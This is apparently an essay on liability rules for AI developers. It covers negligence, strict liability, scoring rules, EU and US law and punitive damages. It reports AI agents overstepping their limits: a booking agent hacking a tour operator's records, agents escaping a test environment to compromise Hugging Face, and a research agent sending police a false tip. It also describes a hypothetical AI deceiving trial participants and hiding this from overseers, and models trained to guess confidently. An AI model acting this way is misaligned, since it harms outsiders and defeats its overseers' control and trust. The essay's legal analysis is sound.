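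Negligence does slightly better here than strict liability for the exact harm. If a court knows the true figures and treats skipping the tests as careless, the developer can escape all liability by testing, including liability for the harm that testing cannot prevent. By the developer's own estimate, that is worth 1 percent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, which exactly matches the cost of testing. Negligence loses this advantage if the court is as badly informed as the developer. *Efficient liability law* makes the general point that precautions mostly follow the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and the victim's beliefs under negligence.

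According to *Beyond Liability* (Parisi and Luppi, 2009), people who think that accidents happen mainly to others take excessive risks even when they have accurate statistics. *Optimal Liability for Optimistic Tortfeasors* (Luppi and Parisi, 2024) adds that people tend to overlook their own biases and so do not fully correct for them. A developer could accept an industry-wide accident rate and still think its own engineers were better than average. An insurer that based its premium on its own estimate of the risk would not depend on the developer's opinion.

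### Overconfident executives and bank risk

Researchers usually identify chief executives as overconfident if they keep holding share options they could exercise at a large profit, because they are betting heavily on the company. *CEO Overconfidence and Financial Crisis* (Lin, 2016) describes research in which Lin and three colleagues applied such a measure to listed American banks from 1994 to 2009.

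| | Overconfident chief executive | Other banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly loan growth outside crises | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in property loans outside crises | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Banks that replaced their chief executive in crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Banks that failed in crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

These banks seem to have learned little from their losses. Those with overconfident chief executives before the 1998 Russian financial crisis were still likely to have them before 2007. Lin thinks banks with an aggressive culture tend to hire such people, so the figures do not show how much of the risk came from the executive and how much from the bank.

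The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017) judged it by how much money American banks set aside for bad loans. Moderately confident banks increased their risk and lending faster than overconfident ones before 2007, and lost the most in the crash. This measure describes the whole bank, while Lin's describes one person, which may explain some of the disagreement.

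Stricter regulation seems to have restrained overconfident executives when having their own money at risk had not. In *Taming Overconfident CEOs Through Stricter Financial Regulation*, Kassner (2023) followed 238 American financial firms from 1999 to 2019. Before the financial crisis, an overconfident chief executive raised a firm's risk by more than 15 percent. This effect disappeared under the stricter rules that followed and reappeared after Congress relaxed many of them in 2018. It shrank significantly only at firms subject to the stricter rules, so a general change of mood after the crisis is a less likely explanation.

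Those rules made several changes at once, including requiring risk committees and chief risk officers who could challenge the chief executive. Kassner suggests that such checks may have helped, but he also cites research by Balasubramanyan and colleagues that found no significant effect of the committees and officers on risk. It is therefore unclear which rules mattered.

Deferred pay is unlikely to make overconfident executives more careful. Researchers identify these executives by their choice to leave large sums at risk in their own banks when they could have taken the money out. Deferral requires all executives to leave money at risk, which the overconfident ones already do voluntarily.

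### Charging developers for their forecasts

A regulator could instead ask a developer, before release, to state the chance that its system will cause serious harm, then charge the developer according to how wrong the forecast proves to be. To encourage honesty, the charge would have to follow a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the lowest average charge when they state the probability they actually believe.

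The best-known example is quadratic. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and multiplies the result by a fixed sum. The application to AI here is only an illustration and assumes a fixed sum of $1 billion and a true chance of harm of 5 percent.

| Developer's forecast | Charge if harm occurs | Charge if it does not | Average charge |
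| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $902.5 million | $2.5 million | $47.5 million |
| 1% | $980.1 million | $0.1 million | $49.1 million |

An honest forecast saves the developer only $1.6 million on average. The extra charge for a misleading forecast equals the fixed sum multiplied by the square of the error, and 0.04 squared is only 0.0016. If a forecast of 1 percent helped a developer win one large customer, it would probably be worth the charge. The rule works much better for more common events. Stating 10 percent when the truth is 50 percent would cost an extra $160 million.

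Other proper scoring rules penalize people more heavily for dismissing rare events. A logarithmic charge, for example, rises without limit as the forecast probability of the actual outcome approaches zero. Suppose the regulator scaled it so that a developer who forecast a 1 percent risk would again owe about $980 million if the harm occurred. Understating the risk would then cost the developer an extra $8.8 million on average, still far less than the $200 million cost of testing.

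A scoring rule also can't correct a developer that sincerely believes its 1 percent estimate. It rewards people for reporting their beliefs honestly and gives them some reason to improve those beliefs, but here learning the true figure would save the developer only $1.6 million in quadratic charges.

Outcomes would not expose the error quickly either. If every release had a 5 percent chance of causing a serious harm, a clean record would become unlikely only after about 60 independent releases. Scoring forecasts works better for small, frequent failures, such as the everyday misbehaviour that developers can predict by simulating deployment. A regulator could score those forecasts within weeks, but a developer who forecasts everyday failures well might still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe.

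### Tests that reward AI models for guessing

Scoring also affects how confident AI systems are in their answers. Language models sometimes produce plausible false statements, known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that these persist partly because the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

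Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each answers 60 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 8 right. The second model ranks higher, with a score of 68 to 60, although it also gave 32 confident false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 90 percent confident can then expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining, so answering raises its expected score only if its confidence is above 90 percent. In the example, the cautious model still scores 60, and the guesser falls to −220.

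"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main AI tests deduct points for wrong answers. It argues that a separate hallucination test would do little because developers would still compete for high scores on the main ones. Three of the four researchers who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

The argument about incentives is persuasive, but scoring is unlikely to be the only cause. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors would arise in the first stage of training even if every training text were true. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in those texts appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* adds that people who rate answers during later training often prefer confident ones, so the model learns to sound sure.

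*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS) (2026)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. It also cites research that found larger models can judge fairly well whether they know the answer to some kinds of question. Developers can use this ability when they train a model to decline to answer, so the proof does not excuse every confident error.

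Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal deduction for a wrong answer might reflect the harm it would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies so much by user and task. Liability could partly match the penalty to the harm after it occurs. If each false medical answer cost a developer nine times what a correct one earned, the developer would have a reason to train the model to answer only when it was at least 90 percent sure.

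### Who should pay for a confident false answer

The legal rule matters because a developer can reduce its liability without making its model's answers more accurate. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech? (2023)* warns that if the law penalizes only recklessness or worse, developers may avoid finding out what their models produce. Under negligence, they might spend money on standard warnings without changing the answers. In both cases, the answers could still sound just as certain.

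*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models the choice between developer liability and user liability. For example, a doctor can follow an AI system's recommendation immediately or check it first, and may harm a patient if the recommendation is wrong. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the doctor can't see how much it has spent.

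If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks whenever checking is worth the effort, but the developer spends nothing on reliability because customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in reliability, but the doctor can pass the damages on to the developer and may check too little. A doctor who cares a lot about reputation may instead check too much or avoid the system.

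Better checking by users can lead a liable developer to build a less reliable system, because the developer then saves less by making the system more reliable. In one of De Chiara and colleagues' examples, the harm is 20, the risky treatment is dangerous 30 percent of the time, and a hallucinating system recommends it in half of those cases. An extra percentage point of reliability therefore saves the developer 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.03. If doctors check every recommendation to go ahead and catch 80 percent of hallucinations, the saving is only 0.006.

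Making the user liable can be better only when it leads to worthwhile checking, which happens when the system is moderately reliable. Once a system is so reliable that users wouldn't check it even if they were liable, making the developer liable is always better, because only the developer can still reduce the harm. The case for developer liability should therefore strengthen as AI improves. But the same model can be reliable at one task and poor at another, so the best rule may also depend on the task.

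De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the user has checked the answer. This rule encourages too much checking, and users would need to prove they had checked. With a very reliable system, users would stop checking and the developer would again have no reason to invest.

The model assumes that the developer knows the true risks. If a liable developer thinks the treatment is dangerous 6 percent of the time when the true figure is 30 percent, its expected saving from each extra point of reliability falls from 0.03 to 0.006. The saving would fall by the same amount if doctors caught 80 percent of the errors, but here nobody is catching them. The model also leaves out users who trust a system because it sounds certain, and who would check less than they should even if they were liable for the harm.

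De Chiara and colleagues find that if customers could see how reliable each system was, making the user liable would be enough to produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment. Users would pay more for a system that was less likely to get them sued, so the developer would profit from improving it. Independent tests of accuracy and calibration could give customers some of that information before anyone is harmed.

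## Which later harms an AI developer would have to answer for

Under current American law, a developer that took reasonable care before releasing an AI agent would probably owe nothing if the agent later damaged a stranger's computers. If the stranger were a company, it could not claim under the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), either, because the law compensates only people. What a developer must answer for depends on what the victim has to prove, how soon they must prove it, and whether the liability rule has to be in force before the release.

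### Fault, defect and strict liability in one case

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and a travel company uses it to build a booking agent. In August a customer asks the agent for a place on a full tour. Without being told to, the agent breaks into the tour operator's computers, frees a place and corrupts the booking records, which costs the operator $5 million. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

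Under negligence, the operator has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a very similar case, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. The paper argues that the developer could plausibly be liable if it had not guarded against this. A court would consider expert opinion, safety laws and normal practice in the industry. It would also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, which AI companies' own warnings about misuse make harder for them to deny.

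Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the average damage a model does to outsiders from $10 million to $4 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer that skips the test is negligent and has to pay, because the test costs less than the $6 million of damage it prevents. A developer that runs the test owes nothing for the $4 million that remains.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage whether or not it runs the test. It still has a reason to run it, because the $2 million test plus $4 million in remaining damage is less than the $10 million in damage without it. The two rules differ more in how they affect the decision to release. If the model would earn $5 million before these costs, a developer facing only negligence runs the test, keeps $3 million and releases the model. Under strict liability it would lose $1 million, so it would hold the model back or restrict what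 the agent can do.

That is the right outcome if the $5 million is the whole benefit. But if customers gain another $3 million beyond what they pay, the release would make society $2 million better off, and strict liability prevents it unless the developer can raise its prices.

Negligence is closer than strict liability to the idea of overconfident release, because the court asks whether the developer had done enough to justify releasing the system. Under strict liability the court doesn't ask this, and overconfident developers pay more only because their systems cause more harm.

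Product liability is somewhere in between. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that American law recognises defects in design, manufacturing and warnings. The tour operator would probably argue that the agent's design was defective, but the operator would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few cases on software, and courts usually held that it isn't a product unless it is part of a physical object.

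The EU directive removes that doubt for anything placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, extend this to software that customers use through the cloud. The victim has to prove that the product was less safe than the public has a right to expect and that this caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

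As a company, the tour operator still gets nothing under the directive. A freelance photographer whose laptop the agent had wrecked would be compensated for part of the loss. The directive covers a laptop used for both work and private life, but not data used for work, even if the photographer also used that data privately. Lost income counts only if it results from damage the directive covers. Victims can still seek compensation for everything else under national law.

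American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be treated the same way because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to agree if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

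The result for the tour operator would vary a great deal.

| Rule | What the operator must show | If the developer ran the test | If it skipped the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Owes nothing | Pays |
| American product liability | The model is a product and is defective | Depends on the design and warnings | Depends on the design and warnings |
| EU directive | Companies cannot claim | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
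| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the damage | Pays | Pays |

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts usually refuse to apply strict liability to a dangerous object after the maker has sold it or otherwise given up control of it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still change it or switch it off, so a court might decide that the developer never gave up control. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has a better argument that it did, so court-made strict liability could be weakest for models that the developer can never recall.

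### How a victim would prove what happened

Even under strict liability, the tour operator has to show who caused the damage. At first it has little more than the intruder's network address from its own records. It has to use that to find the travel company, and then it needs the travel company's records to establish which model and version the company was using, what standing instructions it had given the agent and what the customer asked for. The developer may hold the only record of what the model did between the request and the break-in.

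An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the responsible developer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

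In a negligence case, the operator also has to show that better safeguards would have prevented the break-in. It can test this by replaying the customer's request many times, with and without the missing safeguard. Suppose the agent breaks in 12 times out of 100 without the safeguard and once out of 100 with it. The safeguard would have prevented 11 of every 12 break-ins, so there is about a 92 percent chance that it would have prevented this one. That is well above the usual standard in civil courts, which generally require only that something be more likely than not.

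If the safeguard would have reduced the number of break-ins only from 12 to 8, the chance that the developer's carelessness caused this one would be 33 percent, and the operator would probably lose. Every other victim with the same evidence would probably lose too, so the developer would pay nothing even though its carelessness had caused a third of the break-ins. Strict liability avoids this problem because the operator would only have to show that the agent broke in.

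The replay also requires the version that was running in August. If the developer has deleted that version, nobody can run the replay. Requiring developers to keep retired versions and activity logs would probably help victims as much as changing the standard of fault.

The EU directive addresses part of the problem by making evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. According to the recitals, this can include documents the developer has to compile. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, for example, according to the recitals, by lacking legally required logging.

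If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the case depends on how an AI system works internally, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, so liability is far from automatic. But the victim does not have to explain the inner workings of a system that its own makers may not fully understand.

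American courts have less formal ways to reach a similar result. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* analyses an American bill that would allow a similar inference about AI design defects, if the incident is of a kind that such defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else.

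Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the common view that AI is so opaque and unpredictable that existing causation rules fail. He calls this view technological exceptionalism. The red-light example supports him where the harm is obvious and only one system was involved. The example is less help to the tour operator, who has difficulty finding out whose system was involved.

Several companies may have contributed to the same break-in, for instance if the travel company gave the agent more access than it needed. The directive lets a victim recover the whole loss from any company that is liable under it and leaves the companies to divide that loss among themselves. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce what a developer owes the victim, although the victim's own carelessness can.

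### Risks that nobody knew about at release

Suppose the tour operator proves all of this, and the developer replies that in January nobody knew agents could behave this way. A court can judge a product by what people knew when the company sold it or by what they know at the time of the trial. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar examined this choice in a 1998 article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*

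Under the directive, liability depends mostly on earlier knowledge. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is called the state-of-the-art defence or, among European lawyers, the development risk defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. If a university team had published the flaw before January, the developer would be liable even if none of its engineers had read the paper.

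The defence also depends on what people could have discovered later, while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If a researcher publishes the flaw in April, a developer running the model on its own servers would probably lose the defence for a break-in in August, because it had four months to act. A developer that can no longer update a customer's copy could still rely on what people knew in January.

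EU countries may keep existing laws that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular types of product if they can justify them in the public interest. The same AI system could therefore expose its developer to hindsight liability in one EU country but not another.

Charging a developer for a risk it could not have known about can still encourage precautions, because some precautions work against unknown risks. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, watch what its agents do, limit their access and keep the ability to switch them off. It can also look for new risks. Suppose a $3 million study has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 million of damage. The study prevents $5 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing, and a developer that expects to pay for the damage from every flaw will do it.

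A well-applied state-of-the-art defence would give developers the same incentive to do research as hindsight liability, because it wouldn't cover a flaw that a study would have found. But it requires a court to work out, years later, what a study nobody ran would have shown, and hindsight liability doesn't. If courts tend to believe developers who say that nobody could have known, developers will do too little research.

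Judging developers with hindsight can also discourage the safety research that courts want to encourage. Suppose a developer invents a safeguard that would bring in $4 million of extra sales but lead to $6 million in claims by making older copies look defective. The developer would do better to keep the invention secret. The directive reduces this danger by providing that a newer and better product does not on its own make the older one defective. A court using hindsight would need a similar rule.

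For overconfident release, the state-of-the-art defence seems about right, provided the developer has to prove it. The defence excuses a developer that was unlucky because it had no way of knowing about a flaw. A developer that barely looked before release trusted its system more than the evidence supported, and the defence does not protect it if a proper search would have found the flaw. The main argument for full hindsight liability is that it also compensates people harmed by flaws the developer could not have known about.

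### How long the developer should remain liable

The directive sets two time limits. A victim has three years to start a claim from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, whatever the victim knows, unless a case has already begun. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. This extension doesn't cover property or data, so someone who discovers after 11 years that an agent corrupted their family photographs is too late to claim.

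An incident that came to light in October 2026 shows why the first limit should depend on discovery. One of Anthropic's Claude models, working as an internal research agent, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic seems to have found out only when it reviewed its agents' logs, and it told the authorities months after the event, according to Kahn.

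Suppose instead that the tip had named an innocent person and the police had damaged that person's home in a search. The person would have known about the damage immediately, but not that an AI system had caused the search. Under a rule like the directive's, the three years would start only when the person could reasonably have learned of Anthropic's role. If the three years ran from the date of the damage, a developer would benefit from being slow to check its own logs.

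The ten-year limit has to work for models that developers replace within months, because a model's effects don't end when it is taken off the market. Suppose a model goes on sale in February 2027, writes a security flaw into a customer's software in March, and its developer withdraws it in September. A criminal might find the flaw in 2031. The life of the software a model wrote is a better guide to how long its developer should be liable than the length of time the model was on sale.

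Suppose that each year a fifth of the harms still hidden come to light. A three-year limit would then cover about 49 percent of them, a five-year limit 67 percent and a ten-year limit 89 percent. Nobody has good figures for AI, and the real rate will differ between a break-in and a slow psychological injury. Until better evidence exists, ten years seems a reasonable limit, partly because it is also the longest window in the British clawback rules for bankers, where regulators had much more experience of late losses.

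Under the directive's recitals, a new ten-year period begins when an update, or a system's own continued learning, substantially modifies the product. In the example, a substantial change in June 2027 would move the end of the period from February to June 2037, while a minor update would not change the end date. The developer also remains liable for failing to provide an update that the product needs to stay safe, as long as the product is under the developer's control.

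A long time limit has practical weaknesses. Logs may be lost, and the developer may go out of business, well before it ends. Kahn reports that Character.ai, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Litigation adds to the delay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment often comes several years, or even decades, after the victim files a claim. The people who approved the release may have left long before then.

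### New laws and old releases

A clawback clause can take back a banker's pay years after the award, but the banker knows about the clause from the start. The American clawback rule does not apply to pay received before it took effect. A law that made developers pay for harm from systems they had already released would be different, because they would learn of the rule only after deciding to release them.

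The EU directive is of the first kind. Models put on the market on or after 9 December 2026 come under the new law, and earlier ones stay under the 1985 law. A developer can't avoid the new law forever by releasing a model early, because a substantial update after that date would probably count as a new product.

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time. The Supreme Court has long limited this ban to criminal punishment. New criminal penalties for AI developers could therefore cover only conduct after the penalties took effect, but new civil liability might cover earlier conduct. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Court presumed that a statute does not impose new liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so.

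Even a clear statute has to satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease who had already left the industry, since it was rational to charge the companies that had profited from the miners' work. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court considered a 1992 law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care, although the company had left coal mining in 1965. Five of the nine justices found this unconstitutional, but they did not agree on the reason.

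The strongest precedent for retroactive liability is the Superfund law of 1980, which lets the government make companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. Courts have applied it to waste dumped before 1980, whether or not the company was careless. A Missouri chemical maker buried about 85 drums of waste on a farm in 1971. In 1986, a federal appeals court ruled that the company and a vice-president who had personally arranged the disposal both had to pay.

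Congress could probably write a similar law for AI. A statute passed in 2027 that covered releases from 2025 would reach back a much shorter time than the one in *Eastern Enterprises*. The comparison with Superfund is strongest for dangerous models that people can still download, because they keep creating risk, as buried waste does. It is weaker for a single break-in that ended years ago.

A liability law passed after a model's release could compensate victims, but it could not undo the release. It might still make developers monitor or withdraw old models, and developers who expected it might make different decisions before release. A developer that saw a 30 percent chance of such a law would count $10 million of future harm as a $3 million cost. If the rule were announced in advance, the developer would count the full $10 million and would know what standard it had to meet.

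Relying on existing law has some of the same drawbacks as a retroactive statute. When a court decides for the first time what care an AI developer owed, it applies that standard to a system released years earlier, when the developer could only guess what the standard would be.

### American proposals in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Prompt disclosure would be useful even without a new liability rule, because victims need to know which company to sue.

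Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable under existing law. In October, Weil called for changes that would make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Rossini (2026) also finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

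If a human employee had broken into the tour operator's computers as part of the job, the travel company would normally be liable, even if its managers had been careful. An AI agent is not a legal person, and Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) points out that American courts have not squarely decided whether such rules apply to it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to cover AI agents acting for their designers or users.

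Some lawyers think the gap is smaller than it looks. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford paper which argues that a system's autonomy should not by itself free the people behind it from responsibility. That argument is convincing when someone built or used the agent carelessly, but it does not help a victim when everyone took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway, which seems to be the case Weil has in mind.

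Three proposals would fill the gap in different ways.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When they would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Murphy bill in the Senate | Developers and operators of agents | After hacking by an agent. Developers would be liable if they had not put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills |
| Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act | Developers | After harm to others, even if the developer took reasonable care |
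| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | After catastrophic harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose both civil and criminal liability (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its test of reasonable limits is close to negligence, so the tour operator would still have to argue about how careful the developer had been. Trahan's draft would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and of the three proposals it would probably help the tour operator most.

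The most detailed proposal is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Harm counts as catastrophic if at least 100 people die, at least 500 are seriously injured, critical infrastructure is significantly disrupted or property damage reaches $1 billion. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. A developer that publishes its model for download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

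The tour operator's $5 million loss is far below the threshold. But the bill counts harm over any 12 months, so 200 similar break-ins by the same model within a year could reach $1 billion, if courts treat corrupted records as property damage. At $990 million the developer would owe nothing under the bill, while slightly more damage could make it liable for the full amount. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to dispute how much damage occurred and which incidents should be counted together. The bill leaves other claims in place, so victims of harm below the threshold could still sue for negligence.

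One objection to strict liability is that it would hurt open models. A developer that gives its model away earns little from each user and has no control over what users do, but might still have to pay for the damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill limits strict liability to very large models and catastrophic harm, but it may still stop some companies from publishing their best models. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous those models are. Kahn mentions that strict liability might also lead AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the customers' work itself.

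Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues more generally against state liability rules, and *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to him. Frazier fears that differing state rules would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and he considers it too early to apply existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. The point about norms is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence requires a court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which is hard if the industry has not worked that out. The concern about differing state rules is harder to dismiss, and a federal law would address it better than 50 sets of court decisions.

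Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. The tour operator never agreed to deal with the agent and had no say in its testing, while the developer and the travel company both profited from its use. Strict liability is therefore most persuasive when an agent harms strangers and its developer still runs it and can switch it off. The case is weaker when the injured party is a paying customer who knew the risks, or when thousands of people have downloaded and changed the model.

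## How much an AI developer would pay and who would share the bill

A developer worth $5 billion cannot pay for $200 billion of damage, even if a court orders it to. Legal scholars disagree about how to handle the remaining $195 billion. Some would make the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident. Others would require it to carry insurance up to a fixed limit, or make its rivals pay the rest. Another proposal would shield developers from some claims if they submit to private inspection.

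### Harm too large to pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too big for compensation. Some would leave nobody to sue or no working court, and others would bankrupt the developer. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that the largest insurance policies paid around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

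A developer that cannot pay in full also has too little reason to be careful. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the average loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to developer | Total cost to society |
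| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it can lose at most $5 billion, even though the comprehensive programme would be far better for everyone else.

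Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here, since a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. That is right if the court requires the advanced programme, which costs $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer is still better off spending $10 million and risking bankruptcy.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

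Weil would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens, in cases where they still can. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's loss that usually punishes bad conduct. Weil would use them to charge a developer for the much larger harm it risked but happened to avoid.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

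The jury then considers what else could have happened and finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

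- *S* is the punitive award to one victim.
- *N* is the average harm the developer risked but could never have paid for, here $2 billion.
- *C*ₚ is that victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total payable harm from the system. Here the ratio is one to 100.
- *E*ₚ measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injuries would halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
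- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the payable harm.

The last ratio gives a larger share of the money to victims of the most revealing accidents. Suppose the same system also made $10 million of billing errors, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2 compared with 1 for the deception, for an average of 0.6. The trial participants would then share about $1.67 billion and the overcharged customers about $0.33 billion. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total, but it would save more by preventing deception than by preventing billing errors.

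Estimating *N* is the hard part. Weil suggests testing for particular routes to catastrophe. If tests gave a 10 percent chance that the system could take over a power grid and a 2 percent chance that it would do so if it could, the combined chance would be 0.2 percent. Adding up the chances for each known route gives a minimum for the total risk, since nobody can list every route.

The jury would use the risk estimate that a reasonable person could have made at release. This helps with overconfidence, because a developer that put the risk at 0.02 percent would still owe the full $2 billion. But that developer would probably also underestimate its chance of an accident that led to a trial.

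A more serious problem is that the near miss may never happen. If a visible failure like the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of happening, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. To charge the developer for the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company. Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, which would produce the larger award, but suggests estimating it from the harm actually done, which would produce the smaller one. He accepts that his plan works badly if warning accidents are unlikely.

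### Trout's objections

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could carry out this plan. It would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate constitutional due process. Accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to identify, and different juries would estimate the risk very differently. Developers might then decide that spending on good lawyers would protect them better than spending on safety research.

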